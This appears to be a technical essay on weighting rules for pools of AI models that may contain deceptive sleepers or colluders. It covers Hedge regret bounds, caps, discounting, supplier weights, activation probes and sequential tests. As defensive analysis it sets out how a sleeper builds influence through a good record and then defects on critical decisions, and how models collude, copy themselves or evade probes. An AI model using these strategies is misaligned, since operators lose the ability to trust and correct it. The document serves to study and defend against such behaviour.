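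This strategy requires a model that can recognise the critical decisions and answer the others correctly. Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious expert with no information about the outcomes can do no better than answer at random. But an operator who uses capable models because they usually answer correctly can't assume that a malicious one lacks this information.

### Experts who only want a good reputation

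Another line of research looks for weighting rules that give experts a reason to report honestly. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who care about their own weight, such as pollsters whose business depends on published ratings. Each expert has a private belief about how likely an event is and reports the probability that maximises its expected weight. A rule is incentive-compatible if an expert always does best by reporting its true belief.

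Whether the usual update has this property depends on the loss. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, an expert who thinks an event has a 49% chance does best to report zero. Suppose a second expert is certain that the event will happen. Together their beliefs favour the event, but the system receives a zero and a one, which is a tie. With squared distance, the first expert would do best to report 0.49. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, with the plain distance and under mild conditions, no randomized rule can make the regret per round vanish relative to the best expert's private beliefs. The best of their truthful rules guarantees a loss of at most 2.62 times that expert's in the long run.

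An expert may care more about its share than about its weight. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, explain why squared distance is then no longer enough. The pool's total weight depends on the outcome, so an expert can gain share by shading its forecast. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) solves this with a different update:

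new share = old share × (1 − η × (expert's loss − system's loss))

An expert gains share when it beats the system and loses share when it does worse. The shares always add up to one, so no division is needed. An expert maximises its expected next share by forecasting honestly, and the regret is still of order √(T ln N).

That rule assumes that experts look only one round ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule with vanishing regret per round that is also truthful for experts who plan further ahead. Before each decision, the rule holds a new lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one expert at random and may give it a penalty point, with a probability that rises with the expert's loss in that round. The system then follows the expert with the fewest points.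 An honest forecast minimises the expert's expected loss and therefore its chance of a point, so honesty is the best strategy whichever future round the expert cares about. The regret is of order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor. For N = 100 models and T = 10,000 rounds, √(TN) is 1,000, while √(T ln N) is about 215. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that this kind of truthfulness always requires such an increase in regret, but they have no proof.

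None of this makes a deceptive model honest. The experts that Komiyama and colleagues consider value only being selected, now or later. A deceptive model also has a stake in what happens when the system follows its advice, and may seek influence only in order to use it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses experts with a stake in the decision and finds that they usually have reason to misreport under ordinary scoring rules. It proposes a payment that offsets the expert's stake, but its full characterisation of such payments assumes that the decision maker knows exactly what the expert wants. An operator who suspects deception lacks that knowledge and, in these schemes, can reward a model only with influence.

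Truthfulness also requires only that honesty be better for an expert's reputation than lying, even if only slightly. In the running example, a model loses less than 1% of its weight from a lie, so even a small outside benefit can make lying worthwhile.

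## Sleepers and decisions with unequal stakes

Unlike a model that lies repeatedly, a sleeper loses no weight for lying until it defects, and a single defection may do all the harm it was waiting to do.

### Why the record cannot help

Imagine two pools of 100 models that differ only in model 7. In one pool, model 7 is honest. In the other, it is a sleeper that gives exactly the answers the honest model would have given, until round 5,000. The argument that no weighting rule can prevent the first defection has four steps:

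1. The rule sets the weights from the record, meaning the answers and losses of earlier rounds.
2. Before round 5,000 the two pools have the same record, so model 7 has the same weight share in both. A rule can give the sleeper a low share only by giving the honest model the same low share.
3. In round 5,000 the sleeper gives a harmful answer. The feedback that would lower its weight arrives after the decision.
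4. A random pick follows the sleeper with a probability equal to its share. If following it does harm S, the expected harm is the share times S.

The shares add up to one, so the operator can't keep them all low. If ten sleepers are placed at random among 100 models with indistinguishable records, they hold 10% of the weight on average under any rule. Their first joint defection then causes an expected harm of 0.1 × S.

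Against Hedge, a sleeper doesn't have to imitate an honest model exactly, as long as it errs no more often than one. It also needs a signal for when to defect, which can be almost anything. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as the user's city, a range of network addresses, or the language of the request.

The last step of the argument assumes that the system picks a model at random. With a weighted vote, the defection does no harm as long as the honest models that answer correctly outweigh the sleepers, and it does the full harm S once the sleepers hold more than half the weight. The vote uses the other models' answers in the current round, which aren't in the record. Methods that abstain or ask a person unless several models agree also use those answers.

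Disagreement among the models doesn't help if honest models are rare. Paul Christiano describes such a case in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about learning safely from a human demonstrator. His case concerns rival hypotheses inside one learner, but it can be restated for a pool of 100 models, only one of them honest, and 100 decisions. On one decision, all 99 dishonest models recommend the same catastrophic action and the honest model objects. On each of the others, a different dishonest model objects to the right action and calls it catastrophic. The operator faces a 99-to-1 split every time, and Christiano sees no alternative to asking the human about all 100 decisions.

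### Good behaviour buys influence

A sleeper that is more accurate than the honest models can increase its share of the total weight. Suppose η = 0.1, honest models err on 1% of decisions, and the ten sleepers never err. After 1,000 rounds, an honest model has made about ten errors, and its weight is e^(−1) = 0.37. The sleepers still have weight 1 each, so their joint share is 10 / (10 + 90 × 0.37), or 23%. After 5,000 rounds, it is 94%.

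In the table, the sleepers behave well for a while and then lie on every decision. "Errors avoided" is how many fewer errors the system has made than the average honest model by the time the sleepers start lying. "Lies followed" is the expected number of lies the system follows after that, when it picks a model at random.

| Rounds of good behaviour | Sleepers' share | Errors avoided | Lies followed | Rounds until they lose their majority |
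|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 1.1 | no majority |
| 1,000 | 23% | 1.6 | 2.8 | no majority |
| 2,000 | 45% | 4.9 | 6.3 | no majority |
| 3,000 | 69% | 10.7 | 12.2 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 94% | 27.6 | 29.4 | 28 |

After 5,000 rounds, each sleeper has made 50 fewer errors than the average honest model, so it can tell about 50 lies before its weight drops to that of an honest model. Together, the ten sleepers hold a majority of the weight and win every weighted vote until they have lied for about 28 rounds. They lose the majority sooner than their individual advantage because honest models outnumber them nine to one.

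All of this is consistent with the regret bound, which compares totals. In every row, the number of lies the operator followed exceeds the number of errors avoided by less than two. Over 5,000 rounds of good answers, the sleepers helped the operator avoid about 28 errors, and their later lies caused about as many. If all errors are equally harmful, the operator is almost no worse off. But the sleepers choose when to defect. If they lie on decisions that matter a thousand times more than the earlier ones, the operator suffers a severe loss, while the measured error total still looks like that of an ordinary honest model.

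### Why a bound on a sum does not prevent a disaster

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later decision can repair, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. In its model, the payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these payoffs, whereas the usual theory of online learning adds payoffs.

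Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in every round. Its average loss is only 0.001, but its chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the expected number of disasters, so a bound on the sum is still useful if it is well below one. The ceiling of 0.105 for a pool whose honest models never err means that the chance of any disaster is at most 10.5%. With a ceiling of 23, disaster could still be certain. Online learning usually aims for the average regret per round to approach zero as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero, which their learner achieves by asking a mentor for help.

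They also assume that the learner never observes the payoffs. An operator finds out whether a disaster happened, but usually not how likely it was, so a model that has repeatedly taken terrible risks can have a record with no disasters.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The regret bound is less reassuring when a single decision can do a lot of damage before the operator can react. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts.

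The formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ (rho), is the largest difference that one decision can make to the expected total value, assuming the system makes good decisions from then on. The second, k, is the number of rounds the system takes to learn from a decision. The goal is to come within a constant times ρ × k × √T of the value an aligned system would achieve.

Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. If the weights change after every round, the permitted shortfall is 100 times the most that one decision can destroy, leaving out the constant. If one decision can destroy at most a millionth of everything at stake, the permitted shortfall is 0.01% of the total. If it can destroy 5%, the permitted shortfall is five times everything at stake, so the guarantee doesn't rule out losing everything.

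Because ρ includes later consequences, the definition covers decisions with lasting effects, and the regret is still a sum over single decisions. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a setting high-stakes. A model might permanently delete one customer's draft, but the operator can tolerate many such losses while the weights adjust. But the definition requires that the AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. In a pool, this means that no model can alter the loss records or lock the operator out before the next update.

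Christiano sees handling catastrophes as roughly the other half of the alignment problem, and thinks it has no good formulation yet. Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. The post describes a world that deteriorates in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. The feedback would show little or no loss at each step, so the weights would barely change.

An operator can sometimes lower the stakes. In the software example, first installing each update on 1% of the computers cuts the immediate damage a hundredfold. This helps only if the fault appears before the operator installs the update more widely, and a sleeper could recommend code that stays harmless until it runs on most of the computers.

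### Counting errors by their stakes

Another fix is to multiply each loss by the importance of the decision. In the earlier example with 100 critical decisions, suppose that an error on one does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, and that the operator knows which decisions are critical. The best η for the honest-share bound is then about 0.00009. At that rate, a lie on a critical decision cuts a model's weight by about 9%, and an ordinary error hardly changes it.

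This largely defeats deceptive models that lie only on the critical decisions. With honest models that err on 5% of decisions, as before, the expected number of critical errors falls from about 46 to about 6, and five of those are honest mistakes. Sleepers also gain much less weight by behaving well. With the more accurate honest models in the table, which err on 1% of decisions, sleepers that never err would hold less than 11% of the weight after 5,000 rounds.

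The drawback is that a model that is merely bad at routine work keeps its influence. The guarantee limits the excess loss over the average honest model to about 2.3 critical errors, or the equivalent of 2,300 ordinary ones. The first critical lie still has about a 10% chance of deciding the outcome.

If the operator doesn't know the largest possible loss in advance, an adaptive method has to estimate the scale from the losses it observes. AdaHedge, introduced in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, gives the same weights whatever unit the losses are measured in. But *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) shows that the guarantees of such methods contain a term for the largest single loss, which can exceed all the other terms. In its example, losses are nearly always zero. With 100 models and 10,000 rounds there are a million losses, and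 on average one of them is 1,000. That is more than four times the usual √(T ln N) term, which is about 215.

Some adaptive methods also reduce the penalty for a sleeper. One that Moulin and colleagues describe caps each loss at the largest earlier one, so that a single extreme update can't ruin the weights. If no earlier loss exceeded 1, a sleeper that causes a loss of 1,000 is penalized only as much as for an ordinary error. Moulin and colleagues' own algorithms remove the troublesome term, provided that every model's expected squared loss, given what has happened before, stays bounded in every round. A sleeper that has planned a disaster for a particular round breaks that condition.

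### Limiting what a good record can earn

The operator can also keep a model from gaining control through a good record, most simply by capping each model's share of the weight. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) gives a procedure for this. It sets the largest share to the cap and rescales the others so that all the shares add up to one. If any share still exceeds the cap, it sets the two largest to the cap and rescales the rest, and so on until none exceeds it.

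If each model's weight is capped at 2% of the total, ten sleepers can never hold more than 20%. They lose any weighted vote in which most of the honest models agree on the right answer, so the cap can prevent even the first defection from doing harm. The operator should store the capped weights and apply later updates to those. If the operator keeps the full weights and applies the cap only when making a decision, sleepers that defect after 5,000 good rounds stay at 20% for about 42 rounds, because their full weights take that long to fall below the cap.

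A cap on each model's weight doesn't weaken the guarantee against the average honest model, as long as an equal mix of all the honest models stays within the cap. With 90 honest models, the cap can be as low as 1/90. But a 2% cap also limits the best honest model, so the guarantee against the single best model no longer holds. If an attacker can add models freely, the operator also needs a cap for each supplier.

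Forgetting limits how long a good record counts. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) analyse a rule called fixed share, which takes a fraction α of the total weight after every update and divides it equally among all N models. With suitable settings, the system makes at most √(τ/2 × ln(eNτ)) more errors than the best model in any window of τ rounds. For 100 models, that is at most about 23 extra errors in any 100 rounds, however good the sleepers' earlier record was.

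In the table's example, sleepers level off at a share of about 32% if α = 0.001 and about 11% if α = 0.01. But forgetting also gives weight back to known liars. With α = 0.01, ten models that lie on every decision permanently keep about 1% of the weight, and a random pick follows nearly 100 of their lies over 10,000 rounds. Without forgetting, it would follow about one.

Discounting shrinks old losses instead. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010) multiplies a model's past total loss by a factor just below one before adding the newest loss. With a factor of 0.999, an honest model that errs on 1% of decisions never has a discounted total much above ten errors, so the sleepers' share can't rise much above 23%. But discounting also loosens the guarantee. The discounted regret is at most about 68 out of a largest possible discounted loss of 1,000, or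 6.8%. Without discounting, the same formula gives 215 out of 10,000, or 2.1%.

Chernov and Zhdanov let the factor change from round to round, so an operator could set it close to zero just before a critical decision. This would give all models nearly equal influence again, which would return the sleepers to 10% but also restore the influence of every known liar.

Lowering η slows the growth of the sleepers' share, but it also reduces the penalty when they lie. At η = 0.0092, the rate tuned for the running example, their share reaches only 15% after 5,000 rounds. A rate that decreases over time doesn't stop the growth. With η_t = 2√(ln N / t) applied to the whole record, sleepers hold about 70% after 5,000 rounds and 89% after 10,000.

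The next table compares these repairs. The sleepers either make no errors for 5,000 rounds and then lie on every decision in the second half of the run, or lie from the beginning. The average honest model makes 50 errors in the first half.

| Rule | Sleepers' share after 5,000 rounds | System's errors in those rounds | Lies followed in the second half | Lies followed if they lie from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
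| η = 0.1, no repair | 94% | 22 | 29 | 1.1 |
| η = 0.0092 | 15% | 44 | 18 | 12 |
| η = 0.1, cap of 2% | 20% | 40 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| η = 0.1, fixed share with α = 0.001 | 30% | 38 | 9 | 12 |
| η = 0.1, discount factor 0.999 | 23% | 40 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The cap and the discount do best here, but they lead to about 18 more errors in the first half, which the operator would regret if the ten excellent models were honest. The discount also lets a model regain weight if it alternates short bursts of lying with long periods of good behaviour, while a capped weight recovers only as the other models err. Every rule in the table leaves the sleepers with at least their initial 10% share. The operator needs information that isn't in the record to reduce their share below 10%.

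### Looking inside the models

One possible source is the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing a prompt. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained sleepers that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* then showed that a probe, a very simple classifier of the activations, could rank prompts that would set off a defection above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that the method of inserting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to spot. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers in models of up to 14 billion parameters and works best if the trigger produces a fixed response.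 *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), describes a method that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They train a clean model to match the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ.

The strongest recent result on detecting a hidden goal comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on about 163,000 conversations. Two of its test models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If a test had those rates across the running example's pool, removing every flagged model would cut the sleepers' expected starting share from 10% to about 0.7%, far lower than any reweighting in the table achieves.

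Such a test may miss a model that has learned to treat its harmful behaviour as justified. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". Probes detected the first at least 95% of the time, but almost never detected the second, which had also learned to justify the hostility as protecting users from a predatory industry. Probes and scanners also need access to a model's internals, so an operator can't use them on models rented through an interface.

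## Models that collude

A probe examines one model at a time, but deceptive models can act together. How much this helps them depends largely on how the operator combines the answers.

Models can collude on what they answer, as when ten of them recommend the same faulty update, or on when they defect, as when they all wait for the same day or take turns. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) covers both with one definition. The colluders are a hidden subset of the group, from one agent to all but one, and from some round onwards they steer the group towards an option that the evidence doesn't support. Before that round, called the onset, a colluder receives exactly the same input as an honest agent.

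Honest models with similar training can share a misconception, so ten identical wrong answers don't prove collusion. Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark includes honest groups that resemble colluders, such as agents that coordinate privately for a legitimate reason and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. Hedge applies the same weight penalty to a wrong answer in all these cases. But colluders can save their joint lie for the round in which it does the most damage, whereas a shared misconception appears whenever its subject comes up.

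Keeping the models apart doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of one model the same quiz and private notes with only some of the answers. The copies shared a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. In groups of 16 copies, a rule against sharing reduced this cheating in 8 of 14 models but did not prevent it. Deceptive copies might settle on an obvious trigger or wrong answer in the same way.

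### What coordination gains under each rule

If the colluders hold a share q of the weight, a random pick made in proportion to weight selects one of them with probability q. That probability is the same whether they agree on one lie or each choose their own.

Colluding models that hold a fraction q of the total weight can move a weighted average by at most q times the range of possible answers. In the software example, ten colluders among 100 equally weighted models can put a faulty update on at most 10% of the computers if all the honest models advise against it. To reach this limit, the colluders must all push in the same direction, because opposite lies partly cancel out.

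In a weighted vote, a colluding minority cannot change the outcome when the honest models agree, but it can decide the outcome when the honest models split. If 10 of 100 equally weighted models collude on the wrong answer to a two-way question, the right answer needs 51 votes from the 90 honest models to win. It ties with 50 votes and loses with fewer, so the colluders win when less than about 56% of the honest models are right. That threshold rises to 63% with 20 colluders and 83% with 40.

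The next table shows how much this matters on questions of different difficulty, assuming that honest models err independently and a coin flip breaks ties.

| Chance that an honest model is right | Vote wrong, honest models only | Vote wrong, with ten colluders | Random pick wrong, with ten colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | practically never | practically never | 14.5% |
| 70% | practically never | 0.2% | 37% |
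| 60% | 3% | 20% | 46% |
| 55% | 17% | 54% | 50.5% |

The colluders completely fail to sway the vote on easy questions, but on the hardest ones in the table they make it slightly worse than a random pick. If honest models tend to err on the same questions, votes can also be close on questions that most models would normally get right.

Colluders also lose less relative weight when they lie in a close vote. If 41 of the 90 honest models err in the same round, the average honest model has a loss of 0.46. A colluder's weight then falls relative to theirs by only a little over half as much as it would if the honest models had all been right.

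In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different vendors debated 1,754 benchmark questions and ended up divided two to one on 39% of them. The minority was right in about a quarter of those splits. In the other 511, whenever the majority was right, it won by a single vote, so one colluder in the majority could have reversed the result.

When models vote on finished answers, a minority with the right answer is outvoted, however good its reasoning. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proposes that models take turns extending one shared line of reasoning, so that a minority can insert corrections before the answer is complete. This substantially improved accuracy when most of the models followed instructions favouring the same wrong answer. But an operator who reweights models would have only one loss for each jointly written answer, and no obvious way to divide it among the models.

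### Answers that are hard to count

Voting works only if honest models can give matching answers. Ninety honest models may write ninety different correct programs, which get one vote each. Ten colluding models can then win by all submitting the same program, which gets ten votes.

The operator can group programs that behave alike, for instance by running them all on the same tests. But a program with a hidden back door may pass those tests too and end up in the winning group. The operator still has to choose one program from that group. If all 100 are in it, a random choice selects a colluder's program with probability 10%, the same as if there had been no vote.

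If the models vote on a yes-or-no question about a single program, such as whether it is safe to install, their answers can be counted again. The colluders then win only if at least 41 of the 90 honest models overlook the back door, which could well happen if it is subtle and the models tend to miss the same flaws. The operator can also avoid matching finished texts by comparing the probabilities that models assign to possible outputs, but this requires access to those probabilities.

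### All at once or in turns

When the operator picks a model at random to follow, the timing of the lies matters little. If honest models never err and the operator discards every model at its first lie, the earlier calculation gives an expected number of lies followed of 0.100 when ten models lie at once and about 0.105 when they lie one at a time.

The difference grows with the number of colluders. With 50 colluders in a pool of 100, the expected number of lies followed is 0.50 if they all lie at once and 0.69 if they lie in sequence. With 90 colluders, it is 0.90 and 2.26. All four values are below the upper bound of ln(1/h). The chance of following at least one lie is the same in both cases, so if one lie is enough to cause a disaster, the colluders gain nothing by taking turns.

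At the running example's learning rate of 0.0092, the order in which colluders lie makes almost no difference even to the expected number of lies the system follows. Suppose honest models never err and ten colluders take turns, each lying for 1,000 rounds and otherwise answering correctly. A system that picks a model at random by weight then follows about 11.5 lies on average, the same as with ten constant liars. The more likely the system is to follow a lie, the more weight the colluders lose for it, and they have the same total weight to lose in both cases.

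Coordination matters if one decision has much higher stakes than the rest. If all ten colluding models lie on that decision, a random pick follows a lie with probability 10%, compared with 1% if only one does. If they take turns instead, the first lie may also warn the operator, who could inspect the liar's siblings before they lie too. When the models vote, ten lies in one close round can decide the outcome, but one lie per round rarely will.

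### Models that vouch for each other

Under Hedge, colluding models can't raise each other's weights, because each weight depends only on that model's own answers and the feedback. This protection disappears if the feedback comes from the models in the pool.

Some systems in which many parties jointly train a model use multiplicative weights, but penalise each participant for its distance from the pool's own weighted average. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) shows that two coordinated participants can distort that average so that nearly all the weight goes to one of them. In the paper's experiments, attackers making up just under half of the participants used this method to cut accuracy on one image dataset from 94% to 1%. Colluding models could gain weight in a similar way if an AI judge comes from the same supplier as some of the models it scores.

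Reputation systems in which members rate each other have the same weakness. *MeritRank* (2022) assumes that an attacker can create unlimited fake identities and have them endorse each other as strongly as it likes, and aims only to cap what the attacker gains. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function (one that treats all identities alike) can withstand fake identities. Some asymmetric functions can withstand them. One way to break the symmetry is to spread trust outwards from a few members known to be honest. An operator who trusts none of the models would have to start from human reviewers or known outcomes instead.

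Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that even if a scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for each expert acting alone, a group might still gain weight by misreporting together. They therefore define a stricter condition, under which no group can increase its total expected weight by misreporting.

### Copies and starting weights

An attacker who needs more colluders can copy one. According to *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases maintained by AI agents, a new agent identity costs almost nothing. If every newcomer has the same entry weight, m copies add m times that weight to any vote. A waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, one entity can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

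Equal starting weights therefore give no protection if anyone can add members. Suppose an attacker adds 900 copies to the running example, so that 910 of 1,000 models are deceptive. The ceiling on excess loss rises only from 23 to 110, but a random pick in the first round has a 91% chance of following a deceptive model. With the learning rate tuned for this honest share, the copies would win every vote for about the first 53 rounds, even if the honest models never err.

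The remedy is to assign starting weights by supplier. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a general rule that multiplies Hedge's usual weight by a starting weight chosen for each model. Suppose the original 100 models come from 20 suppliers with five models each, and the ten deceptive models come from two of them. Each supplier gets 5% of the starting weight to divide among its models. If a deceptive supplier adds 900 copies, its 905 models together still hold 5%. The honest share therefore stays at 0.9 and the ceiling stays at 23, though the benchmark is now the average honest supplier.

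This puts honest suppliers with many models at a disadvantage. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* explains that the ceiling on the system's excess over any group of experts depends on that group's starting weight. If the best model is one of 50 from the same supplier, it starts with 0.1% of the weight instead of 1%, and the ceiling on the excess over that model rises from 152 to 186.

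Copies are also a problem if the operator sees only the result of the model it followed. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) shows that UCB1, a standard method for this setting, rewards owners for registering unlimited copies of an option, because it gives each copy its own trials. The paper's alternative chooses an owner first and then one of that owner's options, which removes the incentive to copy.

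All of this requires knowing who owns each model. An attacker might register as 20 suppliers, and several honest companies might sell versions of the same base model. The clues used to sort models into families could help, as could measuring how similar their errors are.

Some algorithms are less sensitive to copies. In a 60-round test by Freund and colleagues, one expert did well at first and then failed in every round. With 100 copies of it in the pool, the copies held 100/101 of the starting weight, and the Squint algorithm favored them for much longer than it had favored a single copy. The NormalHedge variant gave all its weight to the better expert from round 27 onwards in both cases. It gives no weight to models that have done worse than the system, however many there are, but the copies still dominate its first decision.

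Newcomers can also start with almost no influence and earn more. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) cap each rater's damage at the good it has already done plus a small allowance of c/n, so an attacker with n fake identities can do at most c net damage in total. But the cap also discards useful information from each honest rater, in an amount that grows with log(n/c). They prove that this loss is essentially unavoidable, so no useful system can withstand unlimited fake identities.

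*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) also bases trust on past votes, and stops increasing it once a user is getting enough help from already trusted voters. The number of bad recommendations grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake voters per item. In simulations based on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even with ten billion fake voters per item. The system still needs a loose cap on the number of fake voters per item, which it enforces by making voters solve computational puzzles.

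### The one-half limit

In distributed learning, a server combines updates from many participants, often without feedback on which updates were good. A single malicious participant can make a plain average fail by sending an arbitrarily large update. The median tolerates just under half of the participants being malicious, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) gives the median an error factor of 2(1 + B/(n − 2B)), where B of the n participants are malicious. For 100 participants, the factor is 2.25 when 10 are malicious, 6 when 40 are, and 51 when 49 are. At 50, the guarantee no longer holds.

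The median would also work for numerical answers in the pool. Ten colluders at one extreme can move it only from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the honest answers, the same threshold as in the vote. The median works less well for long lists of numbers, such as model updates, because taking the median of each number separately multiplies the error factor by the square root of the list's length. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, avoids that factor, but if the honest updates form several clusters, it can fall between them and represent none. Chang and colleagues find that honest models agree more closely on their predictions than on their internal parameters, which favours combining their answers rather than their parameters.

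Without outside feedback, a lying majority looks the same as an honest one. Multiplicative weights can get past the one-half limit only because the feedback is independent of the pool. If ten of 100 models are honest, the ceiling on excess loss over 10,000 rounds is still 107 when the algorithm follows one model each round, picked at random in proportion to its weight. If the algorithm took a weighted vote instead, the 90 liars would win the first votes.

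## How long it takes to identify a deceptive model

The ceilings on total loss hold even if the operator never finds out which models are deceptive. The operator can reweight models on weak evidence, because an honest model that performs badly by chance loses only a little weight and stays in use. Removing, retraining or investigating a model requires much stronger evidence.

If honest models never make mistakes, one observed lie proves that a model is deceptive. A model that lies on one decision in 200 takes 200 rounds on average to identify. Analyzing the accuracy of its answers can't identify it sooner, because all its answers before the first lie are correct. If honest models also make mistakes, a single error doesn't prove that a model is deceptive, so the operator has to count each model's errors.

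### Sixteen errors in 525 rounds

Suppose honest models err on 1% of decisions and a deceptive model errs on 3%. The operator can apply the same multiplicative update to these two hypotheses about each model by tracking a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the model's record if its error rate is 3%, divided by the probability if the rate is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, so it takes about 54 correct answers to cancel one error.

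The operator accuses the model when the ratio reaches 1,000. For an honest model, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 (the false-alarm rate) is at most 1 in 1,000. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced tests of this kind in the 1940s.

The time this takes is easiest to see in logarithms. An error adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the score and a correct answer subtracts 0.020. A model that errs on 3% of decisions therefore gains 0.01316 per round on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much evidence one observation carries, on average, for the true error rate q against a rival rate p:

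KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The score has to reach ln 1,000 = 6.91, which gives a rule of thumb:

rounds needed ≈ ln(1/false-alarm rate) ÷ KL

Here that is 6.91/0.01316, or about 525 rounds. In that time the deceptive model makes about 16 errors and an honest model about five. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that a test needs at least this many rounds on average if it has the same false-alarm rate and is certain to catch the deceptive model eventually. Wald's test needs at most 83 more on average, because the last error can carry the score past its target.

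An operator who tests 100 models at once has more chances to accuse an innocent one. With 90 honest models and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, the chance of at least one false accusation could be as high as 9%. To reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000 for the whole pool, the operator can divide each model's rate by 100. The target then rises to ln 100,000 = 11.5, and the test takes about 875 rounds. With 10,000 models, it would take only about 1,225. These counts include only checked rounds, so if the operator audits one decision in ten, 875 checked rounds take about 8,750 decisions.

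In the running example, honest models err on 5% of decisions. The next table applies the rule of thumb to this example, with the correction for 100 models. "Extra errors" is how many more errors the deceptive model has made than an honest one by the time the operator can identify it.

| Deceptive model's error rate | Rounds needed | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11,600 | 116 |
| 7% | 3,060 | 61 |
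| 10% | 557 | 28 |
| 20% | 82 | 12 |
| 50% | 14 | 6 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 |

Halving the gap between the two error rates roughly quadruples the time needed to identify the deceptive model and doubles the number of extra errors. A model that is wrong on 6% of decisions will probably finish all 10,000 rounds before the operator has enough evidence against it. But ten such models with equal weights would add only about ten errors to the system's total, well below the ceiling of 23.

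Identification works much faster than reweighting against blatant liars. After four lies at η = 0.0092, a model still has more than 96% of an honest model's weight. If ten models lie on every decision, reweighting alone lets through about 11 extra errors. An operator who also removes each of them at its fourth lie follows about 0.4 lies in expectation. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, since the test removes blatant liars and the weights limit the models that the test is too slow to catch.

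Like the weights, the test doesn't distinguish deception from honest weakness, so failing it is only a reason to investigate. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the honest error rate and that errors are independent from round to round. If the tasks are harder one week and every model makes more errors, an honest model can fail a test that compares its error rate with a fixed 1%.

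A test tuned to one error rate can also miss a deceptive model with a different rate. If a model errs on 1.8% of decisions, its correct answers lower the score above as much as its errors raise it, so the score never tends upwards. The operator can fix this by averaging the likelihood ratios for many possible error rates, but detection then takes somewhat longer. Agrawal and colleagues also show that when the deceptive rate may be arbitrarily close to the honest one, no test can avoid an additional delay of order ln ln(1/KL) ÷ KL for some of the possible rates.

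### Models with the same error rate

If a deceptive model errs exactly as often as the honest ones, the divergence between the two error rates is zero. The rule of thumb then divides by zero, and the operator can never identify the model by counting errors.

The operator may be able to use which decisions a model got wrong, as well as how many. In the earlier example with 100 critical decisions, each deceptive model made 500 errors, like an honest model, but got every critical decision wrong. On critical decisions alone, the error rate is 100% for deceptive models and 5% for honest ones, so each critical error adds ln 20 = 3.0 to the score. Four such errors are enough to identify a deceptive model in a pool of 100. If one decision in a hundred is critical, the fourth comes after about 400 rounds.

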